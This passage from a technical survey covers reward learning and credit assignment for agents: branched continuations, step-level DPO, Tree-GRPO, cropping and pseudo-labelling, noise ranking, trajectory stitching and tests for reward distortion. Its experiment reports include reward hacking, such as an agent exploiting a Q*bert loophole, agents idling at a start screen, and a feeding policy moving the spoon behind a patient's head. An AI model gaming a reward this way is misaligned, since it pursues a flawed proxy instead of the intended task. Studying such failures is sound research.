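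The measured value of an action depends on which policy continues after it. A weak policy fails after either action and a very strong one recovers from both, so either policy produces ties. When the goal is to improve the current policy, that policy should usually generate the continuations. Both branches also need the same time limit and settings. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a clean version of this design, but for evaluation rather than training. Only the first action differs, and each branch gets the same budget of up to 20 steps more than the reference run needed, with a ceiling of 40.

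The label can come from the true reward, a known answer, a test suite or a person. If a person judges the endings, comparing two actions with five continuations each takes ten judgements for one label. People can also judge the two actions directly, as in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), which collects outputs that people accepted or rejected at individual steps. Judging actions directly needs no continuations, but the judge has to foresee each action's consequences.

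### Restoring a text and restoring a computer

When a language model works through a mathematical problem, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, so it can be restored by feeding both back in. Most reinforcement learning environments are harder to restore to an intermediate state, and Gym, the standard interface for them, only allows a reset to the beginning.

When a model acts as an agent, editing files or using websites, the text is no longer the whole state. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that a text log can then be insufficient to determine even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose a website has two hidden versions, equally common, and an agent choosing between two buttons always happens to click one that works. The log shows only successes, and it would be identical whether the first button works in both versions and the second in only one,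 or the other way round. Choosing the first button over the second would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second. Restoring the site and clicking the other button would show which case holds.

According to Zhang, a branched comparison measures an action's effect only when the system restores everything that affects the outcome, both actions are possible, and both branches have the same continuing policy, time limit, scoring and sources of chance. Even feeding the same text to a model again can add noise, so he recommends running the same branch several times to see how much the results differ.

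Repeating an agent's recorded actions from the beginning doesn't reliably restore its state. *Belayer* (2026) points out that many actions have lasting effects when repeated, as when an agent places the same order twice. Recent systems save the state instead. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves files and memory while the agent waits for the language model's reply, which hides the delay from saving, and can start several copies from one saved point. *Planarian* (2026) also saves the state of remote services, including some with no built-in way to do so.

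### Training the policy on pairs of steps

Many language-model methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) does this by using the policy's own probabilities as a reward. The step-level version applies it to two possible next steps after the same text $h$:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(s^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(s^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^-\mid h)}\right)$$

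Here $s^+$ is the better step, $s^-$ the worse one, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it. The logistic function $\sigma$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the copy.

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) starts from wrong solutions to mathematical problems. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step, and the model then writes several new continuations from the correct steps before it. A continuation that reaches the right answer supplies the better step. In the paper's example, the model had to find the smallest positive number that leaves the same remainder as −2505 when divided by 12. It added $12\times210$ to −2505 and wrote 30 instead of 15. A new continuation divided by 12 instead and found the right answer, 3.

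The continuations here supply only the better step. GPT-4 or a person labels the worse step, and nobody measures how often the model would have recovered from it. Using the model's own corrections worked slightly better than using GPT-4's (55.8% of MATH problems solved, compared with 55.1%). *CPL* (2024) argues that pairing only at the first error explores too little of the possible reasoning, and adds the size of the advantage gap to the loss so that large mistakes count for more.

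Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR) does measure both actions (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*). An agent follows an expert's trajectory and chooses its own action at each step. A frozen early version of the agent then continues five times from each action to score it. If the expert's action scores better by more than a threshold, and the agent's own run also ends worse, the two become a pair. On a shopping task, these scores agreed with hand-written ones for up to 82% of pairs.

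IPR's step-level loss compares everything from the branch to the end, not just the two actions at the branch, so the later steps share the credit. IPR also mixes in DPO on whole trajectories and ordinary imitation of the expert. Removing the step-level loss lowered the shopping score from 71.3 to 66.4, so the branches seem to matter. The published scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best training round for each task. The shopping score was 63.6 after one round, 71.3 after four and 68.1 after five.

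*GPO* (2025) concentrates training on critical reasoning steps and beats ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) samples new pairs from its current policies in each round, so the comparisons don't go out of date. Its method requires only a judgement of which of two steps is better, not an estimate of how likely either is to succeed.

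### Branching inside reinforcement learning

Other successors use the branches within reinforcement learning itself. They build on Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, based on how far that attempt's reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get zero credit and the policy learns nothing from them.

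*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes Tree-GRPO, which runs $M$ full attempts, picks $N$ random steps in each, and continues afresh from each of those steps. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that such a scheme uses as much compute, on average, as $M(1+N/2)$ full attempts. With $M=2$ and $N=2$, it produces six complete attempts with the average compute of four. These are less varied than six independent attempts because they share beginnings.

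Comparing attempts within a tree gives credit to the steps where they differ. Ji and colleagues describe this as equivalent to step-level DPO, but their proof shows only that the two updates have the same direction, not the same weight. It also assumes that every continuation either wins or loses. If the winning continuation has a 50% probability, the weight is 0.25 in Tree-GRPO and 0.5 in step-level DPO with $\beta=1$. At 10%, the weights are 0.09 and 0.9. Step-level DPO therefore gives the most weight to cases where the policy rarely produces the better continuation, while Tree-GRPO gives the most to cases where the policy produces it about half the time.

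*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies branching to long programming tasks, where a single attempt can take hours. It saves the whole disk and the matching conversation after every turn. Each training group has two full attempts and three branches from each. If both full attempts fail, the model reads the test results, picks promising points to return to, and writes a new first action for each branch. The model then continues each branch without further help, and the test suite labels the result. During training, the policy's input excludes the review that led to the new action.

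The table compares the main methods with alternatives that give credit to whole trajectories or estimate it with a separate network.

| Method | Tasks | Alternative | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | MATH problems | DPO on whole answers | 55.8% against 55.0% (7B model), 64.1% against 62.5% (72B) | Adds step checking and sampled continuations |
| IPR | Shopping, database queries, household tasks | DPO on whole trajectories (ETO) | Average score 69.4 against 66.4 | 5.3 hours against 2.5 |
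| VinePPO | Two sets of mathematical problems | PPO with a value network | Reaches PPO's best accuracy 1.5 to 3 times sooner | Each round up to 2 or 5 times slower, depending on the model |
| Tree-GRPO | Question answering with search | GRPO | Better results with a 3B model | A quarter of GRPO's budget |
| SPROUT | Three programming benchmarks | GRPO | 84.3%, 40.7% and 64.0% against 74.5%, 33.6% and 39.3% | 39.5% less time per training step |

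Step-DPO's gain on the smaller model is about the size of the sampling error on 5,000 test problems, so only the larger model's gain is much evidence for the method. VinePPO is the cleanest test of credit assignment because it changes only how PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates advantages. When Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO's value network to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Increasing the number of continuations per state from one to three to nine improved accuracy and shortened total training time, even though each round took longer.

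SPROUT's results look the most impressive but are the hardest to interpret. On two of the three benchmarks, ordinary GRPO left the model worse than it was before training, so part of SPROUT's lead comes from a weak baseline. Compared with the model before training, SPROUT gained 21.6, 3.5 and 14.6 points on the three benchmarks. Branching alone may account for only part of that gain, because the model also chose its branches using detailed test results that GRPO never used.

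### Training a reward model from continuations

A reward model trained on the results of continuations can score many new steps without running more continuations. Math-Shepherd, an early method that Zhang describes, labels a reasoning step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer, then trains a network to predict these labels. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains a network to score steps and uses the scores to weight every step of a solution, whereas Step-DPO uses only the first error.

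Xiong and colleagues tested whether such a network can replace the continuations in IPR. They trained it on 70,000 actions from the shopping task.

| Policy model | Score with whole trajectories only | Gain from the step reward model | Gain from fresh continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 67.4 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.9 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.2 | +4.4 | +5.8 |

The network recovered between two fifths and three quarters of the gain from fresh continuations. It did best on Llama-3-8B, although none of its training actions came from that model. It may therefore be worth using when several models have to learn the same task.

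People usually call these networks process reward models, but a network trained on success rates predicts values. Summing its outputs over a trajectory can reward padding, because each safe but useless step adds another high score. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, addresses this by scoring a state by its worst later step instead of the sum. A builder using such a network in the first section's training loop should take differences between successive outputs, or use the outputs only to rank actions at a shared state.

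### When nobody can go back

A physical robot has no saved state to restore. Someone can shut the door and move the arm back to its starting position, but can't recreate a grip that was halfway to slipping. Small differences between resets add noise, and if a latch loosens with use, whichever action the robot tries last would have an advantage. Outside a simulator, branching is realistic only from states the robot can reach repeatedly, such as the start of the task.

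A conversation with a real user can't be re-run from an earlier turn, because the user remembers what the agent has already said. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) therefore uses a second model as a simulated user. The agent writes several candidate replies, the conversation continues for a few turns after each, and an evaluator scores the results. The labels reflect the simulated user's reactions, which may differ from those of real people.

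Irreversible actions are the hardest case. Restoring a computer doesn't recall an email, and a refund may not undo everything that followed a payment. Even for programming tasks, SPROUT can restore the state from the disk alone only because it forbids background processes and runs each task in its own virtual machine. For agents that send messages or spend money, the branches have to run in a copy of the environment where nothing reaches the outside world, and somebody has to decide how that copy responds.

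## Cutting, recombining and automatically labelling existing trajectories

A project that can't return its robot to an earlier state can still get more training data from its recorded trajectories. A program can cut answered segments into shorter ones, label unanswered pairs itself, or join the beginning of one trajectory to the end of another. This takes far fewer resources than branching or drafting, but most of these methods copy an old answer onto a new pair or use a rule to label it, rather than asking someone a new question. This gives the reward model more pairs to train on but no new judgements, and each added label is only as reliable as the assumption used to produce it.

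| Construction | Source of the label | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping an answered pair | The old answer | The crop still contains the reason for the preference |
| Pseudo-labelling an unanswered pair | The current reward model | Its confident predictions are right |
| Ranking by noise | The amount of noise added | More noise means worse behaviour |
| Stitching two trajectories | An answerer, if somebody asks one | The two parts fit together |

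### Cropping an answered pair

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds cropping and pseudo-labels to *PEBBLE*. During training, it picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, crops both 60-step segments in a labelled pair to that length at separate random starting points, and keeps the original preference label. The crops have the same length because the Bradley–Terry formula adds up rewards, so a longer crop could get a higher total just by containing more steps.

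Suppose segment A was preferred to segment B because the arm in A pulls the door open, for a true reward of 1, while B earns nothing. If the pull is at step 30, the label always stays correct, because every possible crop contains steps 16 to 45. If the pull is at step 58 and the crop is 50 steps long, there are 11 possible crops, and only three include the pull. The other eight show an arm approaching a closed door but are still labelled as better than B. If B had earned 0.3 for touching the handle at step 30, the label on those eight would be backwards.

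Cropping can therefore help or hurt credit assignment. On the full pair, the true reward and a reward that spreads the same total evenly over A's 60 steps both have a loss of 0.31. If the pull is at step 30, cropping to 50 steps leaves the true reward's loss at 0.31 and raises the evenly spread reward's to 0.36, so training favours the true reward. If the pull is at step 58, the true reward's average loss rises to 0.59 while the evenly spread reward's is still 0.36, so training favours the wrong reward.

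When the decisive step is equally likely to be anywhere in the segment, about one crop in six leaves it out. That is tolerable for segments cut at random from longer recordings, but not when people judge whole attempts that end at the moment of success, because only about 10% of crops include the last of 60 steps.

SURF's experiments mostly avoided this problem because walking robots earn reward at nearly every step and Meta-World's hand-written rewards give credit for partial progress. On a walking task with 100 queries, all four crop ranges that Park and colleagues tried improved on PEBBLE, though the widest did slightly worse than the next widest. Multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to them made the agent perform worse.

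### Letting the reward model answer

SURF also draws unanswered pairs from the buffer and uses the current reward model to predict which segment is better. If the predicted probability is above a threshold (0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task), SURF uses the prediction as a pseudo-label and trains on it like an answer. For budgets below 1,000 queries, SURF draws 100 unanswered pairs for every answered one.

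A single pseudo-label has little effect by itself. If the reward model gives the label a probability of 0.99, the Bradley–Terry correction to each step is only 0.01. Cropping makes the correction larger, because SURF takes the label from the full pair of clips and trains on a cropped pair. If the model gives the same label a probability of only 0.88 on the cropped pair, the correction is 0.12, and it trains the model to rank the shorter clips as it ranked the longer ones.

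A pseudo-label can't correct a mistake that the model is confident about. If the reward model confidently scores hovering at the handle above pulling it, pairs that compare the two will pass the confidence threshold with the wrong label, and training on them will reinforce the error.

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six Meta-World manipulation tasks and three walking and running tasks, with five runs of each. With the same number of queries, SURF did better than *PEBBLE* on all six manipulation tasks, and on four of them it matched an agent trained on the true reward. SURF needed 400 queries to learn to open a window, while *PEBBLE*'s paper reports 2,500 for similar performance. On the walking task, SURF's advantage was largest with 50 or 100 queries. Cropping and pseudo-labels each helped alone and worked best together, but lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance.

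An error-free script gave all these answers, so every answer that SURF copied was correct for the original pair. If people gave the answers, SURF would copy any mistake about a pair to every crop of that pair, and the mistake could also affect the pseudo-labels.

### Labelling predicted trajectories

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, extend pseudo-labels to trajectories that nobody has recorded:

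1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on a fixed set of recordings, and three reward models on 100 answered pairs.
2. Run the current policy inside the dynamics models to generate new pairs.
3. Label each pair with the average prediction of the reward models.
4. Keep the pair only if that prediction is confident and the three models agree closely.
5. Retrain the reward models on the answers and the kept pairs, continue training the policy, and return to step 2.

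With a confidence threshold of 0.85 and a limit of 0.05 on the standard deviation, the program keeps a pair with predictions of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96. Predictions of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.75 also average above the threshold, at 0.90, but the program discards the pair because their standard deviation is 0.11.

This filter is the reverse of an acquisition score, because it keeps the pairs for which an answer would add the least information. Sim-OPRL instead sends the uncertain pairs to an expert. The two rules could be combined by sending the expert the pairs that the filter rejects.

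Liu and colleagues tested LEASE on 12 datasets with CQL and IQL, two standard algorithms for learning from fixed data. People had labelled the pairs for the walking and running tasks, while the labels for the simulated hand tasks came from the true reward. Each score in the table is an average over six datasets and three seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The results for 2,000 answers come from earlier work.

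| Tasks and algorithm | 100 answers | 100 answers with LEASE | 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Walking and running, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Simulated hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Simulated hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

LEASE improved all four averages, and in three of the four cases it came within two points of the result with 20 times as many answers. The gain in the first row is less convincing because about 70% of it comes from one set of recordings, where the score rose from 78 to 99 with a standard deviation of 18 between seeds. In the second row, 2,000 real answers led to scores 31 and 38 points higher than LEASE's on two sets that mix expert and mediocre recordings. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the narrow range of behaviour in such recordings, which also limits what the generated pairs can show.

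The filter improved label accuracy less than the paper's text implies, from 85.4% to 87.4% on three simulated-hand tasks. If the 87.4% covers only the pairs that passed the filter, the reward models were overconfident, because about one accepted label in eight was wrong even though the threshold on these tasks was 95%. The filter still seems worth having, because without it the reward models predicted less accurately than models trained on the 100 answers alone, and policies on the walking and running tasks scored about 5% lower than with it.

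The paper also proves an upper bound on the reward model's error, which shows why generating more pairs has limited value. One term of the bound is $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$, where $N$ counts all the pairs, answered or generated, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $\delta=0.05$, going from 100 pairs to 10,100 lowers this term from 0.41 to 0.04. Another term, which generating more pairs doesn't reduce, is the share of wrong labels times the largest possible loss on one pair. If 12.6% of the labels are wrong and the largest loss is 3, as in the earlier amendment for people who sometimes answer at random, this term adds 0.38 and cancels the gain.

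### Ranking by added noise

With a few demonstrations, a project can produce ranked trajectories without any answers to preference queries. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced a method for this called D-REX. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, then runs that policy in the environment at several noise levels. At level $\epsilon$, the policy takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the copied action otherwise. D-REX ranks every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more, and trains the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

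D-REX labels noisy trajectories by the same rule as MoP-RL and Mehta and Losey's method, but it acts in the real environment, so its trajectories include the consequences of the noise. This produces new behaviour, though no person judges it.

The ranking provides coarse credit assignment. Features that are equally common at every noise level, such as the table being in view, cancel out on average, while features that disappear as noise increases get credit. Both the open door and smooth movement disappear with noise, so the reward model may learn to reward smoothness for its own sake.

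Brown and colleagues support the assumption with a calculation. If the copied policy picks the best action with probability $\beta$ and there are many possible actions, the expected number of mistakes in $T$ steps is

$$T\big(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)\big)$$

With $T=100$ and $\beta=0.7$, this gives 30 mistakes without noise, 65 at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 100 when every action is random. But the calculation treats the visited states as independent and counts all mistakes equally, even though one lost grip can matter more than 20 clumsy movements. A further result allows for mistakes that lead to other mistakes, but it shows only that an upper bound on the damage rises with noise, not that the damage itself does.

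The experiments are better evidence. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. Exceptions occurred at low noise levels, because a copied policy without any noise often got stuck, for example by never releasing a new ball in Breakout. A random nudge could likewise help a robot arm jammed against a door frame. On the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues sensibly dropped synthetic pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which learns from demonstrators of mixed ability, warns that the assumption may fail in more complex domains.

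Each robot task used one demonstration and each game used ten, all from partly trained agents. After training on the learned reward, the best agent from three seeds beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. The simulated runner, for instance, scored 973, compared with 188 for its demonstration. The exception was Pong, where the best seed scored −9.5 and the demonstrations averaged 3.7. The largest gain was on Q\*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole to score 22,544, compared with 850 for the best demonstration. An agent rewarded only with 1 for every step it survived scored 17,074 on that game, so most of the gain didn't need the ranking.

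D-REX also needed some human judgement. Some agents learned to sit at the start screen and collect small rewards indefinitely, so Brown and colleagues added four recordings of an agent doing nothing for each game and ranked them last.

Cropping is safer in D-REX than in SURF. D-REX trains on short snippets of its trajectories, and random actions occur throughout a noisy run, so nearly every snippet contains some of the actions that made the run worse. On the Atari games, D-REX also required the less noisy snippet to start no earlier in its run than the noisier one, so that an early stretch of good play wouldn't be labelled better than a late stretch of poor play.

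### Joining parts of two trajectories

Stitching combines parts of different trajectories into a new one. Suppose two recordings pass through the same state, with the gripper closed on the handle. Recording 1 has a gentle approach and a jerky pull, and recording 2 has a rough approach and a smooth pull. Swapping their endings produces a gentle approach with a smooth pull, and a rough approach with a jerky one.

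Suppose the gentle approach is worth 0.3 and the rough one 0, while the smooth pull is worth 1 and the jerky one 0.5. Recording 1 (gentle, then jerky) totals 0.8 and recording 2 (rough, then smooth) totals 1.0, so a Bradley–Terry answerer prefers the second 55% of the time. The result is close to even because the answerer tends to prefer the approach in recording 1 but the pull in recording 2. If we compare recording 1 with the stitched trajectory that shares its approach, the approach cancels and the answerer prefers the smooth pull 62% of the time. If we compare it with the one that shares its ending, the pull cancels and the answerer prefers the gentle approach 57% of the time. Stitching has an advantage over branching here because branching can only produce pairs with a shared beginning.

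These are new questions, so an answerer has to judge them. If the reward model labels them instead, its answers are pseudo-labels, and the questions don't isolate anything the model hasn't already learned.

A join is exact if the two states match in everything that affects what happens next, including velocity as well as position, and variables the recording may leave out, such as how firmly the gripper holds. If the first recording ends with the arm reaching the handle at speed and the second starts with it at rest, the stitched arm stops instantly, which no real arm could do. On a real robot, states almost never match exactly, so a builder has to accept a small gap or bridge it. One practical test is to start a dynamics model from the end of the first part, feed it the second part's recorded actions, and reject the join if the predicted states drift away from the recorded ones.

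*ASTRO* (2025) reports that earlier stitching methods often produced infeasible joins because they planned the connecting states without an explicit dynamics model. Its method generates connections consistent with learned dynamics, and it reports substantial gains on OGBench, a demanding set of tasks for learning from recordings. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) joins segments through a graph of states arranged by the travel time between them. Both papers use stitching to train policies, and neither shows stitched pairs to an answerer, so the case for stitched queries rests on the arithmetic above rather than on experiments.

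### When errors in the reward make bad joins look good

Many policies stitch trajectories together without writing out the joined trajectory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that algorithms which learn the value of each state pass that value back to earlier states. If one recording reaches a door handle and another opens the door from there, the first gains value from the second. If the reward is learned, these algorithms also pass its errors back.

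*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with six states to show how an error in the learned reward can make a stitched trajectory look better than it is. The best route from state 1 goes through state 3 to state 5, and one recording follows it. Two other recordings, one from state 1 to state 4 and one from state 4 to state 5, can be stitched into a second route. The step from 4 to 5 has a true reward of 2, but the reward model estimates 3. If the recorded route is worth 3 and the step from 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, the stitched route is really worth 2.5, but the model estimates 3.5. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore takes the worse route.

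The error can't be detected from the answers, because the only recording that contains the step from 4 to 5 won both of its comparisons. Overrating that step just makes the model's correct predictions more confident. A reward model can therefore rank every recorded pair correctly and still rate a bad join highest. This becomes more likely as the number of possible joins grows. If ten endings are equally good and the model's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the ending it rates highest is overrated by about 1.5 on average. The stitched route would also make a good query, because comparing it with the recorded route from state 1 tests the prediction the policy is about to act on.

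Tu and colleagues limit the stitching instead. Their method, DTR, uses a Decision Transformer, which learns to reproduce recorded actions given the total reward still to come. This keeps the policy close to whole trajectories that earned high reward. DTR adds a value function whose influence on the policy starts at zero and grows during training. It also puts the outputs of several reward models on a common scale before averaging them.

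With 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs, DTR averaged 82.9 on nine walking and running datasets. A Decision Transformer alone averaged 67.5, and IQL, which can stitch freely, averaged 73.3, so avoiding joins altogether is not enough. The strongest competitor, another transformer combined with a value function, averaged 78.3. On six simulated-hand datasets, DTR averaged 49.1, the Decision Transformer 41.3 and IQL 38.1. Keeping the value function's influence constant lowered DTR's walking and running average to 79.6, and removing the common scale lowered it to 80.3.

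Another safeguard is to be pessimistic about the value of uncertain behaviour. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a performance guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm that learns from preferences between whole trajectories. The algorithm differs from its version for numerical scores only in the step that fits the reward. Neither safeguard corrects the reward itself, because that requires an answer to a preference query about the stitched behaviour.

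### Choosing by budget and length

The experiments suggest that, as a rough rule, reusing answers helps most when there are few of them and when the reason for a preference extends over many steps. Constructing new questions seems to make more sense as the budget grows or when the outcome depends on a single moment.

| Answers available | Short segments with reward at many steps | Long behaviour with one decisive moment |
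|---|---|---|
| None | Rank by noise, using well-separated levels | Rank by noise to get started, then collect some answers |
| Up to a few hundred | Crop, and add pseudo-labels with a strict threshold | Don't crop at random; spend the answers on stitched, edited or branched pairs |
| Thousands | Train on the answers and ask about uncertain pairs | Ask about pairs that isolate one part, including joins the policy relies on |

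Noise ranking also requires an environment where random actions are safe, which rules out hospitals and most robots near people. In the middle row, a builder who knows when the decisive moment happens can still crop segments, as long as every crop includes that moment. For example, if an attempt ends as the door opens, the program can cut steps from the beginning of both segments and keep the endings.

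## Checking whether synthesised trajectories have distorted the reward

Reward distortion is an error in the learned reward caused by the synthesised trajectories or their labels. It is easy to miss because the training loss still falls and the model scores well on new pairs made the same way. If every edited copy has lost to its original for some irrelevant reason, a reward model that has learned that reason will pass such a test. The checks therefore have to use trajectories that were not synthesised, and even then accuracy alone is not enough.

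### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward models on up to 52,326 scripted comparisons. The trajectories, much like D-REX's, came from an expert policy run with different amounts of random action. The table shows the results for the largest dataset. Its last column gives the total learned reward for each of two policies, one trained on the learned reward and the other on the true reward.

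| Task | Preference accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's totals for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 99.7% (validation data) | 33% | 86% | 190.6 and 816.0 |

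In the first three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher total to the bad policy trained on it than to the good policy, so the reward was wrong. On HalfCheetah, it gave the good policy the higher total, so the reward was reasonable and the reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to optimise it.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the training data contained a slight correlation between fast joint movement and high reward, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin.

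These trajectories all came from real runs in a simulator, with labels from the true reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about synthesis. They suggest that synthesis could help, since a constructed trajectory with the spoon behind the head would supply the missing comparison. But in a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues added labelled runs from the latest policy over 50 rounds, and the policies still performed badly. So including the agent's mistakes in the training data doesn't guarantee that the reward model will learn from them.

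They also removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities. This greatly improved the reaching policy. A trace left by an editing program acts like one of these distracting inputs, except that the builder added it by accident.

### Five routes to distortion

The table lists five ways in which synthesis could distort a reward. A way is marked "Hypothesis" if the experiments with ReQueST, Sim-OPRL, PRIMT and RL-SaLLM-F don't isolate its effect.

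| Route | Visible symptom | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible or unfamiliar states | High reward for states that no real agent reaches | Vary how realistic the queries must be | Some direct evidence, with mixed results |
| Wrong or assumed labels | People reject many of the labels | Have people label a sample again | Indirect, from noisy labels on real pairs |
| Editing marks that always lose | Harmless edits lower the reward | Score edits that should make no difference | Hypothesis |
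| Queries far from the policy's behaviour | Poor accuracy on the latest policy's runs | Measure accuracy separately on those runs | Indirect, from selecting recorded pairs |
| One AI model creates and judges the pair | The model confirms edits that people reject | Use a different judge, preferably people | Hypothesis |

Editing marks could be especially harmful because they are easy to learn. Suppose a program smooths five steps of every edited copy, and the copy always loses the comparison. A reward model that ignores the door and subtracts 1 at each smoothed step has a loss of only 0.007 on these pairs. The true reward has a loss of 0.31 on a pair that differs by one successful pull. Training would therefore favour penalising smooth movement, and the policy might become jerky.

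The program can take two simple precautions: smooth the original in the same places as the copy, so that both have the mark, and include harmless edits labelled as ties. For the reward model that penalises smoothing, each such tie has a loss of 2.5, compared with a minimum of 0.69, so training would correct the model strongly. Wang and colleagues take neither precaution in PRIMT. They smooth only the copies and discard every copy that doesn't lose. RL-SaLLM-F has the opposite risk, because its drafts always win.

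Even a few wrong labels can matter. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, a script that labelled pairs using the Bradley–Terry model got just under 3% of them wrong. Increasing the number of pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 barely changed that share but seemed to make the resulting policy worse. In another experiment, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than reward models with 98.5% accuracy that had been trained on less data.

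When the same AI model writes and confirms an edit, the confirmation step may filter out fewer mistakes than it seems to. As an invented example, suppose 60% of the model's edits make the trajectory worse and 40% are harmless. If a separate judge confirms 90% of the harmful edits and half of the harmless ones, 27% of the pairs it keeps have a wrong label. If the model that wrote the edits also confirms 90% of the harmful ones but 80% of the harmless ones, because it makes the same mistake about what matters, 37% of the kept pairs have a wrong label. In both cases the filter has removed every pair on which the label and the judge disagree, so their agreement on the remaining pairs can't be used to measure label quality.

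Hu and colleagues found that answers about behaviour the policy no longer produced did little to improve it. They selected their queries from recorded segments, and synthesis could make the problem worse, because a search can find behaviour much further from what the policy does now than its old recordings are. Such queries might only waste answers, though, which is less harmful than teaching a false reward. Stitched trajectories carry the opposite risk, since the policy may rely on a bad join that no query has covered.

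### How realistic the queries should be

The most direct evidence comes from ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues varied its penalty on unrealistic trajectories, $\lambda$, from zero to the strictest setting, where every trajectory follows the dynamics model.

| Task | Best setting | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | An intermediate penalty | Different digits |
| Navigation | No penalty | The agent starts in the opposite corner |
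| Car Racing | Only trajectories that follow the dynamics model | None |

Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation test as a sanity check that would produce this result, and they tried only the two extremes of the penalty. The MNIST result is more informative because neither extreme was best. Even with no penalty, the search on images ran over a compressed code, which ruled out many nonsensical images.

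In Car Racing, removing the constraint made the clips less realistic. For example, in clips synthesised to show novel behaviour, the car drove into the white void at the edge of the map. Reddy and colleagues point out that such clips can be hard for a user to interpret, but human confusion can't explain the drop in performance here because a script provided the labels. Perhaps the script mislabelled distorted images, or some of the labels were for states that the car would never encounter.

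Unrealistic queries plausibly help when the agent will face situations missing from its recordings, and hurt when it won't. But the evidence comes from only three tasks, with three random seeds per setting, and the tasks differed in many other ways. A builder should tune $\lambda$ on held-out real behaviour, and default to a high value if people have to judge the clips.

Pace and colleagues tested Sim-OPRL on the tiny Star MDP, where the recordings give no clear way to reach one of the states. Removing the penalty for uncertain dynamics from the final policy lowered performance because the policy tried to reach that poorly recorded state. This is a planning error that can occur even with a perfect reward. Removing the penalty from the rollouts shown to the answerer also lowered performance. This second result is closer to a test of distortion, but the queries may have wasted answers on unreliable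 predictions without making the reward worse.

They also varied the number and quality of the recordings. With fewer recordings, Sim-OPRL needed many more answers to come within 20 points of the best return. The method that asks only about recorded trajectories showed a similar trend, so scarce data can't be a problem only for synthetic queries. Both methods did best with recordings of nearly optimal behaviour. A fully optimal dataset worked less well because its trajectories were too similar for the reward model to learn much from them.

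### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of answers not used in training that the reward model predicts correctly. It is easy to measure and doesn't require knowing the true reward, but it only covers behaviour like that in the test pairs. A project should therefore report it separately for early behaviour, the latest policy and any rare situations that matter, such as near-collisions.

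The test pairs must be real, and they must not share trajectories with the training data. Tien and colleagues formed their 1,770 test pairs from 60 separate trajectories. With synthesis, this split must come before any copying. Otherwise the training set may contain an edited copy of a test trajectory, and the reward model can judge that trajectory correctly without having learned anything general. Even with a proper split, 1,770 pairs from 60 trajectories are much weaker evidence than 1,770 pairs with no trajectory in common.

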